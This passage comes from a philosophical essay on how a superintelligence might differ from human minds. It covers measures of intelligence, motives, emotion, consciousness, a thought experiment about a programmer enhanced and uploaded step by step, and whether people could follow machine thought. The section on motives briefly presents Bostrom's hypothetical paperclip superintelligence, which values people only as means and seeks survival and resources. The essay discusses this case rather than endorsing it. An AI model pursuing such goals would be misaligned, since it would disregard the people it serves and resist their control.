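where *V*(*μ*) is how well the agent is expected to do in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment with a program one bit longer counts half as much, so simple environments dominate the sum. The definition applies to any agent, but nobody can calculate *K* in general, and its value depends partly on the programming language. It also combines everything into one number, and so hides the unevenness that makes the human map informative.

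In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, rejects any single scale of intelligence. He gives the example of a squirrel, which can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, as no person could. Kelly places human thinking in one corner of a huge space of possible kinds of thinking. He compares future AI to aeroplanes, which fly with propellers and fixed wings, as no bird does.

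Kelly goes too far when he concludes that no machine will outperform people at everything they do. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so improving one dimension means worsening another. That is true for a fixed budget of materials and energy, but a bigger budget can improve every dimension at once. A modern laptop is faster and stores more data than one from 1995.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that human abilities are a small subset of possible abilities. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and says that people fail this test. One of his examples is a program that estimates a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye. He also quotes Yann LeCun, who imagines a device that randomly rearranges the million or so fibres of the optic nerve. LeCun thinks that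 even people who had the device from infancy would not learn to see as well as they would without it, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

Yampolskiy's examples mostly concern perception, speed and what people can learn efficiently without help. They do not show that people could never understand what the programs do. He also quotes François Chollet's remark that people cannot really handle four dimensions, but the four-dimensional maze experiment suggests this is too strong.

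More importantly, Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can attempt. A test based on the map of human abilities will therefore show where a machine falls short of people but will miss any ability that people lack. The ability shown with the photographs of the eye is a small example.

### Motives

A machine could have every human ability without having human motives. Nick Bostrom argues that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. His usual example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It could understand people extremely well and still care about them only insofar as they helped or hindered that goal.

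The thesis has some obvious exceptions, such as an intelligent agent that wants above all to become stupid, or a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent. Bostrom also expects agents with very different final goals to share some intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources, so a superintelligence could pursue some of the same things people do.

Some philosophers object that certain goals are irrational, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would see this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who dislikes pain but does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and that someone with Parfit's odd preference could have plenty of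 it.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense can go with any goal, but that people expect a superintelligence to have general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about whether one's goals are worth pursuing. This is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence could question its goals. It is less clear that it would change them, because it would have to judge them by some standard, and the standard it cares about might be its existing goals.

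J. Storrs Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, suggests that motives would be the main difference between people and what he calls "allohuman" AI, which has a general ability to learn but different senses and built-in concepts. He expects the other differences to matter less, because learning can replace much of what is innate. People have to be taught to read, for example, but with practice they read faster than they can follow speech.

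Some human evidence suggests that a person can lose drive without losing ability. Starting in the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who sat for hours doing nothing and said their minds were empty. When asked to take intelligence tests, some of them scored normally.

### Emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people cannot make good decisions without emotion. He described a patient called Elliot, who had a successful career and family until surgeons removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards, Elliot still did very well on tests of intelligence and memory. But he spent hours on trivial choices, lost his job and his savings, and described these losses with hardly any feeling.

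Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues studied similar patients with a gambling game. Players take cards from four decks. Each card from a bad deck pays $100, but every ten cards also carry penalties of $1,250. Each card from a good deck pays $50, with penalties of $250. Ten cards are therefore worth

10 × 100 − 1,250 = −250 dollars

from a bad deck, and

10 × 50 − 250 = 250 dollars

from a good one. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients showed no such warning and kept choosing the bad decks. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings mark some options as dangerous, often before a person can say why.

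Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more thoroughly and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they did not need an unconscious warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared sooner, patients with this kind of damage played normally. The patients may therefore do badly in the original game because they have trouble changing a learned preference.

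Elliot's life still shows that someone can do well on intelligence tests and lack something that good decisions require. Any mind that acts needs a way to value its options and to decide when to stop considering them. People seem to rely on emotion for much of this, whereas a chess program uses a numerical score for each position. It is harder to say whether something equally unlike emotion could guide decisions about careers or friendships, because no one can write down the rules for succeeding at those.

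### Experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of consciousness in 1995. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning and report, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it feels like to be in it. Some cases suggest that a brain can use information without the person experiencing it. People with *blindsight*, who have damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess the location of a light there. Aphantasia may be another example. People who have it can answer questions that seem to require imagery, so some researchers think they may form images without being aware of them.

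Suppose a machine had no experience at all but reported its own states accurately, and its reports had the internal causes Lindsey looked for in his experiments. For a report such as "I am not sure of this answer", the machine would seem to have everything useful about the human capacity. The report is useful because it is connected to the actual uncertainty, and it is hard to see what a feeling would add. But if Gertler is right that the pain itself is part of the thought "I am feeling *this*", the machine could not have that thought without experience.

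Theories of consciousness differ on whether a machine could have advanced self-inspection without experience. According to *higher-order* theories, such as David Rosenthal's, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it, so a machine with enough self-inspection of the right sort would have experience. According to Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, experience depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, however well it described itself. There is no accepted experiment for deciding between these theories, so the answer remains unknown.

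### Whether better systems become less like people

Kelly expected large artificial minds to be unlike human ones because they would run on silicon. He argued that the material affects which kinds of thinking are practical in real time, and that a very humanlike mind would need something like human tissue. Researchers can now test part of this argument by comparing the internal activity of AI systems with brain activity.

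*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes early work in which researchers trained networks only to recognise objects. The networks' internal activity turned out to predict much of the activity in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The early stages of a network best matched the early visual areas, and its later stages matched the later ones, although nobody had designed the networks to do this. It seemed possible that any system that got good enough at seeing would come to see as primates do.

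More recent results suggest the opposite. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examines whether networks and macaques lean towards the same classification of each image. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, agreed less with the monkeys' brains (the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.70). Training networks to resist misleading changes to images did not make them more like the monkeys either. The title of another paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), states the general conclusion. This resembles the finding that larger language models were worse at predicting how long people take to read a word.

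Other aspects of language models look more human. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of three objects was the odd one out, and compared the results with human answers that other researchers had collected. The models' choices reflected groupings that people also use, such as animals, food and vehicles. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of more than 4,000 words. The ratings agreed well on qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less well on how it looks or smells, and least on which parts of the body people use with it. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual qualities.

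This pattern makes sense if models resemble people most where human writing contains the relevant information. People often write about whether flowers are pleasant but rarely about how their fingers move when they pick one. The pattern also suggests that similarity depends on what one compares, since a system can group objects much as people do while processing an image or a sentence quite differently.

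### Capacities that may be copies

A language model can do advanced mathematics without a hippocampus, childhood or body. But it learned from people who had all three, so its ability does not show that a mind could have developed mathematics without them. Thurston thought mathematicians rely on a sense of space and movement. If he was right, textbooks already contain some of what that sense contributed, and a model could benefit from it without having the sense itself.

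The same difficulty affects the evidence about motives and emotion. A model that gives sensible advice about a friendship may have no feelings, but it was trained on millions of descriptions by people who have them. Its success shows that a system can use the results of human emotion, but is little evidence of whether emotion was needed to produce them.

Models can learn methods that they didn't copy from people. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward any method that works, including ones that nobody has written down. AlphaZero, an older and much narrower system, is the clearest evidence that a superhuman ability need not begin as a human one. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games, and within a day it was stronger than the best existing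 chess program.

But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly. Nobody has built a system with general abilities that learned without human writing or other records of human behaviour. A system that had learned only from its own physical experiments, for example, would be much better evidence of what a mind can do without human help, and its abilities might not fit any of the ten headings in the table.

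## Whether a human mind could become a superintelligence step by step

Engineers might create a superintelligence by starting with a person and adding to them. If each addition were small and left the person recognisably themselves, it might seem that the resulting superintelligence must be an enhanced human mind. We can test this by imagining a programmer called Nora who goes through five changes. She thinks faster, gains a larger memory, acquires a sense for computer code, makes copies of herself, and finally merges with the copies.

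### Methods that people can extend

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers notes that human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it to produce more intelligent children.

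He argues that if people ever build a human-level AI, they will use an extendible method, or one that soon helps them find an extendible method. They will then extend it and get a system more intelligent than any human. The rest of his argument follows Good, who expected each machine to design a better one.

The last step assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers considers this the most promising place to object. He imagines that a 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total would then approach

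1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so even an endless series of improvements would stop about 21 per cent above its starting point.

Genetic changes, drugs, surgery, education or implants could improve a human mind. Chalmers expects these methods to have limits, because brain cells are slow and the brain's architecture may restrict what it can think. He suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage". In *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), he concludes that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up that core.

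### Moving into a computer

*Uploading* means copying a brain's organisation into a computer. In the destructive version, engineers scan the brain slice by slice, as in whole brain emulation. In the gradual version, a tiny device attaches to one nerve cell, learns to do exactly what the cell does, and takes its place before moving on to the next. Nobody can do either with a human brain, but suppose Nora chooses the gradual version and replaces 1 per cent of her brain a month.

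Chalmers uses a case like this to argue that an upload would be conscious. Each new part does the same job as the old one, so Nora behaves normally throughout. If she lost consciousness on the way, it would either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing some tiny part, perhaps a single cell, would end her whole experience. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white but sincerely insist that her colour vision was as good as ever. He finds both very hard to believe and concludes that she would stay fully conscious.

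The case against fading is weaker than the case against sudden loss. People already make large mistakes about their own experience, such as misjudging how much of a desk they see clearly, although Nora's mistake would be far larger. Someone who accepts integrated information theory would also reject the conclusion, since that theory ties experience to the physical parts rather than to what they do.

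The uploaded Nora is no cleverer than she was before, whether or not she is conscious. Chalmers points out that once any brain emulation is accurate, making it more accurate only makes it more like the original. Uploading is useful to Nora because engineers can change a program in ways they cannot change a brain.

### Thinking faster

The simplest change is to run the program on a faster computer. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at a million times human speed a year of thought takes

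31,536,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 seconds.

Nora could think about a problem for more than five years while a kettle boiled. If a friend took five seconds to ask how she was, she would wait almost two months for the end of the question.

The organisation of her mind has not changed. She has the same memories, makes the same kinds of mistake and can still hold only a few things in mind at once. But her circumstances are very different. She could not do experiments any faster than before, and she would be very lonely unless other people ran at her speed. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Even that seems too long, since three weeks would feel to her like 57,000 years.

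Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called fast human thought "weak superhumanity" and did not think it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, speeded up enormously, would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living"; presumably it would not. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Chalmers similarly assumes that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence.

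The dog example shows convincingly that speed doesn't supply a missing capacity, but it is weaker evidence that people are missing one. A dog left alone for a thousand years has no way to write down what it learned in the first century, whereas people have language, writing and mathematics, and can in principle carry out any computation by following instructions. Humanity went from stone tools to computers without any great change in the human brain. So a fast human mind could make a lot of progress, although in her thousand years Nora would lack the variety of people who made humanity's progress possible.

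### Adding memory

Researchers have taken first steps towards the second change with ordinary biological brains. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports work with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded from two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, during a memory task. The patient saw an image, then a blank screen, and then had to pick out the same image from several.

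CA3 normally sends signals to CA1. Hampson and colleagues used the trials a patient had got right to build a mathematical model that predicted the patient's CA1 activity from the CA3 activity. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new image. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), eight patients received this stimulation. Their short-term performance improved by 37 per cent over its earlier level, and their recognition of photographs seen up to 75 minutes before improved by 35 per cent.

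A larger follow-up, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), found smaller gains in 25 people with epilepsy, some of whom had also had head injuries. Those without head injuries recognised 70.6 per cent of images without stimulation and 81.1 per cent with it, a relative gain of about 15 per cent. The injured groups gained about as much. Random or mismatched patterns reduced the scores of patients with serious head injuries from 70.6 to 60.2 per cent, so the pattern itself seems to matter. But the researchers left out pictures of buildings because one type of stimulation always made patients worse at those, which probably inflates the averages.

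In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) worked out a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories, such as animals or tools, in each of 14 patients. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were declines. Nearly all the gains came from patients with impaired memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

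Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, warn that people have read too much into small trials like these. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory". The device seems to help the hippocampus work as well as it would on a good day. It doesn't store anything for the patient, and nobody has shown that it can raise a healthy memory above the normal range.

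### Ten bits a second

Even an implant with a huge store might add little to Nora's thinking. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information passes through human behaviour. Take an expert typist who copies two words a second, with five letters to a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

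2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in activities that depend little on finger movement. In the memory sport of speed cards, competitors memorise the order of a shuffled pack. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits. One champion did this in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. The eyes take in more than a billion bits per second.

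| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Speed cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Someone who learned day and night for a century at ten bits per second would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could hold at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 10,000 times as much. If that is roughly right, people are not short of storage. If Nora's new memory held a terabyte that she could use only by reading it, she would experience about 25,000 years of reading to get through it once, even if running her faster shortened the wait for everyone else.

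Zheng and Meister draw a similar conclusion about brain implants. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink should overcome the slowness of fingers by connecting brains directly to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about ten bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him as well as the implant.

The estimate has attracted criticism. The table includes rates several times higher than the estimate, and Angle puts the bottleneck at under 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which a brain-implant company published. That is still tiny compared with the billion bits coming in each second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection, pointing out that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble.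 Including them would make the total much higher.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure is therefore a poor measure of thinking. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing one of 32 possible moves conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, or one bit a minute, however hard they thought about it.

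The ten-bit estimate is a good reason to doubt that more storage would help Nora if she had to consult it consciously, but a much weaker one if the new memory worked like her own and brought up the right fact when she needed it, without her searching through the rest. Trained memorisers already gain much from fast retrieval of well-organised chunks. With that kind of memory, Nora would know far more than anyone else but still think about a few things at a time, which seems a clear case of an enhanced human mind.

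### Notebooks and AI systems as parts of a mind

Perhaps Nora does not need an implant. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the head can be parts of a person's mind. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there.

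Clark and Chalmers thought that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. Their principle was that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens outside. They thought the notebook qualified, unlike a local library, because Otto always has it with him, can find things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entries because he had accepted them at the time.

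Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being closely connected to a mind does not make something part of it. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Robert Rupert pointed out that human memory has specific features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better when they produce the words themselves.

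A more important difference for Nora is that a notebook does not keep its entries consistent with each other, and keeping them consistent is a large part of knowing something. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably stop expecting to pass it on her way to a restaurant on 53rd Street. Otto can correct the address, but the other entries that depended on it will stay wrong until he finds them.

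In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark argued that people have always thought with the help of tools, and that AI systems continue this habit. He cited evidence that human Go players began to try more original moves after a program had beaten the best of them. He also thought that people would need to get much better at judging when to trust such systems, which is harder than judging when to trust a notebook they wrote themselves.

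The more an assistant can do, though, the less it resembles Otto's notebook. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Then the programs became so strong that the person had little to contribute. If Nora's assistant does nearly all the reasoning and she approves the results, one could still call the pair an extended mind, but it would be odd to say that her own mind had been enlarged.

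### A sense for code

The third change would give Nora a sense for program code, which no human has. Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI such a sensory modality, comparable to human vision, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The human visual system finds edges among millions of points of light, combines them into shapes and recognises a face before any deliberate thought begins. Nora might similarly see at once that two pieces of a program do the same job, or that a later line undoes an earlier one.

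Human programmers seem to have nothing like this. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people while they read short programs. The strongest and most consistent activity was in a network of brain regions that people use for many kinds of difficult task, such as logic puzzles. Reading code apparently takes general mental effort, although experienced programmers learn to recognise common patterns at a glance.

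Brains can learn to use a new sense, at least a simple one. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Miguel Nicolelis and a colleague gave rats an infrared detector connected to the part of the brain that handles touch. Within about a month the rats were using it to find infrared lights they could not see, and the same brain region still responded to their whiskers. Reading is a more familiar example of the brain adapting to something humans did not evolve to do. After years of practice, part of a person's visual cortex responds strongly to written words, and the person can hardly look at a word without reading it.

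These examples suggest that Nora could gain a sense for code and otherwise think much as she did before. Turing's result means that no such sense could spot every program that will never finish. The sense would be a new capacity rather than more of an old one, but gaining it need not make Nora's mind less human, since people who lose their sight in middle age still have human minds. The effect would depend on how she used it. If she could apply it to her own program, it would give her some of the connections between a mind's workings and its reports that people seem to lack.

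### Making copies

Once Nora is a program, she can make a thousand copies of herself in the time it takes to copy a file. Each would start with her skills, memories and plans. No individual human can do this. Identical twins begin with nearly the same genes but share no memories, and the child of a parent who speaks perfect French still has to learn it from the beginning. People can pass on what they know only slowly, through words and examples.

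Institutions already do something partly similar to copying a mind. A restaurant chain can open a thousand branches that follow the same recipes, and an army can train recruits to respond to an order in the same way. However, these organisations copy procedures but not most of what their experienced members know. They also have to pay, persuade and supervise people who have their own aims. Nora's copies would start with the same aims, but they would become less alike as they had different experiences, and might come to disagree over questions such as who owned her flat.

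A thousand copies would not do everything a thousand times faster. If a share *s* of a job has to be done in order, by one worker at a time, *n* workers can finish it

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one worker. When *s* is 10 per cent, a thousand copies are only about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies could make the job ten times faster. The copies would also share Nora's blind spots. Taking a majority vote among them would correct few of her mistakes, for the same reason that recalling an event three times is no substitute for three independent witnesses.

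After this change, each copy is still just as human as Nora was. The group is new, but it is an organisation whose members know each other unusually well. Bostrom would call it a collective superintelligence if it outperformed people by a large enough margin.

### Merging with the copies

Suppose that two of the copies work on different problems for a month, and that Nora then wants to become one person who remembers both months. Developers already do something similar with AI models. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took several models that had started from the same parameters and then trained separately, and averaged the results. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the parameters of two such models, the merged model has

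(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)/2.

The averaged model was often more accurate than the best of the separate models. The method depends on the models having a common starting point, because corresponding parameters in two unrelated models usually have different functions.

Nora's copies would have a common starting point too, so engineers could at least try it. But she wants to keep two sets of detailed memories, which is harder than improving accuracy at a single task. If each connection in her brain helps to store many memories, combining the changes from the two months could damage both sets, much as further training can make a language model forget what it learned before.

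The nearest human counterpart may be an ordinary brain. Its two halves exchange signals through a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, which surgeons have sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. When researchers showed a picture only to the right half of such a patient's brain, the patient often reported seeing nothing, because the left half usually controls speech. Yet the patient could pick out the matching object with the left hand. A unified mind evidently needs a lot of internal communication.

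Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, also have a connection between their brains. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, structures that relay signals from the senses. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, but they are still two people with different tastes and temperaments.

Institutions are a poor guide to merging minds. After two departments combine, people can read each other's reports, but nobody remembers the other department's meetings as their own. The merged Nora would remember being in two offices on the same Tuesday. She might remember promising the same afternoon to two friends, or liking a colleague as one copy and falling out with him as the other. Human memory can do without exact dates partly because a person is in only one place at a time. To avoid confusion, Nora's memory would have to record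 which copy each memory came from, and her plans, loyalties and sense of her own past would have to allow for several histories. If thousands of copies separated and merged every day, her life would keep very little of the organisation of a human life. Of the five changes, this one is the most likely to make her something other than an enhanced human mind.

### What a series of small steps can prove

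Nora could divide any of these changes into smaller ones. She could double her speed twenty times instead of multiplying it by a million, or merge a single afternoon's memories before trying a month's. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. Nora has a human mind at the start.
2. No single small change turns a human mind into a mind of another kind.
3. Therefore Nora has a human mind at the end, however many changes she makes.

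This has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet someone who keeps removing grains will eventually have none left.

If being of the same kind depends on resemblance, a series of changes can produce a mind of a different kind even though no single change does. Suppose two minds are of the same kind if they share at least 90 per cent of their organisation, and each change alters a different 1 per cent. After ten changes, the mind is still of the same kind as the original, and after twenty, it is of the same kind as it was after ten. But it now shares only 80 per cent of its organisation with the original, so those two are of different kinds. Similarly, every animal in the line from ancient fish to human beings belonged to the same species as its parents, yet humans are a different species from those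 fish.

A gradual path also does not show that its start and end differ only in degree. Turning a left glove inside out one finger at a time makes it a right glove, but this changes its arrangement rather than its size. Chalmers's gradual uploading avoids this problem only because each new part does exactly what the old part did. Nora's later changes alter what the parts do, so she cannot use his argument to show that her mind stays human.

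The argument also fails in the other direction, because a mind that engineers built from scratch could still turn out like ours. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of sensitive cells, although their last common ancestor had no such eyes. The resemblance is incomplete, since octopuses lack the blind spot that people have where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Knowing where a mind came from may help us guess what it is like, but we still have to check the guess against how the mind works.

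If every small step is possible, then nothing in human nature prevents a person from becoming a superintelligence. Nobody yet knows whether every step is possible, because all the later ones depend on uploading.

### Whether Nora would survive

Whether Nora still has a human mind is a separate question from whether she is still Nora. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are very different, but they are the same animal. Chalmers argues that gradual uploading would preserve the person. If replacing 1 per cent of a brain does not end someone's existence, then Nora after one month is Nora, Nora after two months is the same person as Nora after one, and so on up to the hundredth month. This argument is better than the one about kinds because identity is transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic has to say that one of the replacements killed her, or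 that survival comes in degrees and she survived less with each replacement.

Other cases suggest the opposite. Suppose that engineers scan Dave without harming him and start the upload while he is still alive. Most people would say that the living man is Dave and the upload is a copy. Chalmers asks why the upload should become Dave merely because the engineers destroy the original. He leans towards thinking that people would survive even destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, 38 per cent thought that someone would survive a teleporter that destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 per cent thought they would die.

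In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whether or not the later person is strictly identical to the earlier one. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being five. Nora's copies cannot all be identical to her, since they are not identical to each other, but on Parfit's view each can have everything that matters in her survival.

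Parfit also thought that connectedness matters in its own right, and connectedness fades. Suppose that 90 per cent of Nora's psychological connections last from each year to the next. After ten years she keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and after fifty years about half of 1 per cent, even though the chain from year to year is unbroken. If her mind ran at a million times human speed, she would live through those fifty years in 26 minutes, so a friend who went out for lunch might return to find that she barely remembered their friendship. Better memory would help a good deal, but not if Nora remembered her old ambitions perfectly and no longer cared about any of them.

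The philosopher Nicholas Agar had a similar worry. He opposed *radical enhancement*, which means improving human abilities far beyond what is now possible for people. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepted moderate improvements but argued that radical ones threaten a person's identity and much of what they value. People care about human achievements partly because they can imagine themselves in the achiever's place. Someone who could prove any theorem in a second might find their years as a struggling student as remote as most adults find learning to walk.

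Agar's critics can reply that growing up has much the same effect. A four-year-old would not understand or want most of an adult's life, and few adults regret having lost interest in toy trains. But a child will change anyway, and has parents who know from experience what adulthood is like. Nora would be choosing to change, and nobody could tell her how it had turned out for anyone else.

Agar was even more worried about uploading, and offered an argument like Pascal's wager. If uploads are conscious, a person who uploads gains some abilities and years of life beyond what good biological treatments would provide. If uploads are not conscious, the person has died, and the upload will still report that everything went well. He concluded that even a small chance of the second outcome makes uploading irrational. The argument is persuasive for a healthy person with plenty of time left, but much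 less so for someone who is about to die and has little to lose.

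## Whether humans could follow a superintelligence's thoughts

Even if Nora survived all five changes, her old friends might no longer be able to follow her thoughts. The same worry applies to a superintelligence built from scratch. Some philosophers and scientists think people could in principle follow any thought that any mind can have. Others expect a superintelligence to have thoughts as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a dog.

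Part of the disagreement is about what "follow" means. A person can carry out every step of a calculation without knowing what it is for, or understand the main idea of a proof without checking the steps. So even if people could follow a superintelligence's thoughts in one of these ways, they might not be able to in the other.

### Doing a computer's work by hand

The most optimistic argument relies on *computational universality*, the ability, given enough time and memory, to carry out any computation that any computer can. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did sums for a living. He imagined such a person working with a pencil and squared paper, and broke the work into steps so small that a machine could do them, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving to the next square. He then showed that one machine could imitate any other machine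 of this type by following a written description of it. A person can follow such a description too, which suggests this argument:

1. Everything a digital computer does consists of simple steps that follow fixed rules.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any such steps.
3. A superintelligence running on a digital computer would think by means of such steps.
4. Therefore a person could, in principle, carry out every step of its thinking.

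The argument is sound, but the time needed is enormous. A single modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ elementary steps in a second. A person who did one step a second and never slept would need

10¹⁵ ÷ 31,536,000 ≈ 32 million years

to reproduce that one second. If all eight billion people alive shared the work perfectly, they would finish in about 35 hours. However, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would give them about 400 years of work every second.

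### Steps without understanding

Even someone who had 32 million years might learn very little from the exercise. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to match the shapes of the characters and copy out replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle has no idea what they mean.

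Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either. Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the person, the rulebook and the paper. This dispute hardly affects the universality argument, because both sides agree that the person carries out every step without understanding the conversation.

The same would happen to someone who worked through a language model's calculations by hand. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word, or part of a word, that it produces. At one a second, these would take a person about 500 years, and at the end they would have no idea why the model had produced that word. To understand that, they would still need experiments like those Kantamneni and Tegmark used to find out how their models add.

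One way to test for understanding is to ask for predictions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person who has grasped a machine's concept should be able to say how the machine will classify cases the person has not seen before. If *f*(*x*) is the machine's verdict on case *x* and *g*(*x*) is the person's guess, the score is the share of new cases in which

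*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

With unlimited time, though, someone in Searle's position could get full marks by consulting the rulebook. The test is more informative when people have to answer much faster than they could run the program. Someone who understands division, for example, can tell at once that 7,000 ÷ 7 is not 10.

### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that humans are *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that can be understood. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, he means by a *good explanation* one that accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of a goddess, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a much better explanation because nobody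 can change its details freely. It also implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

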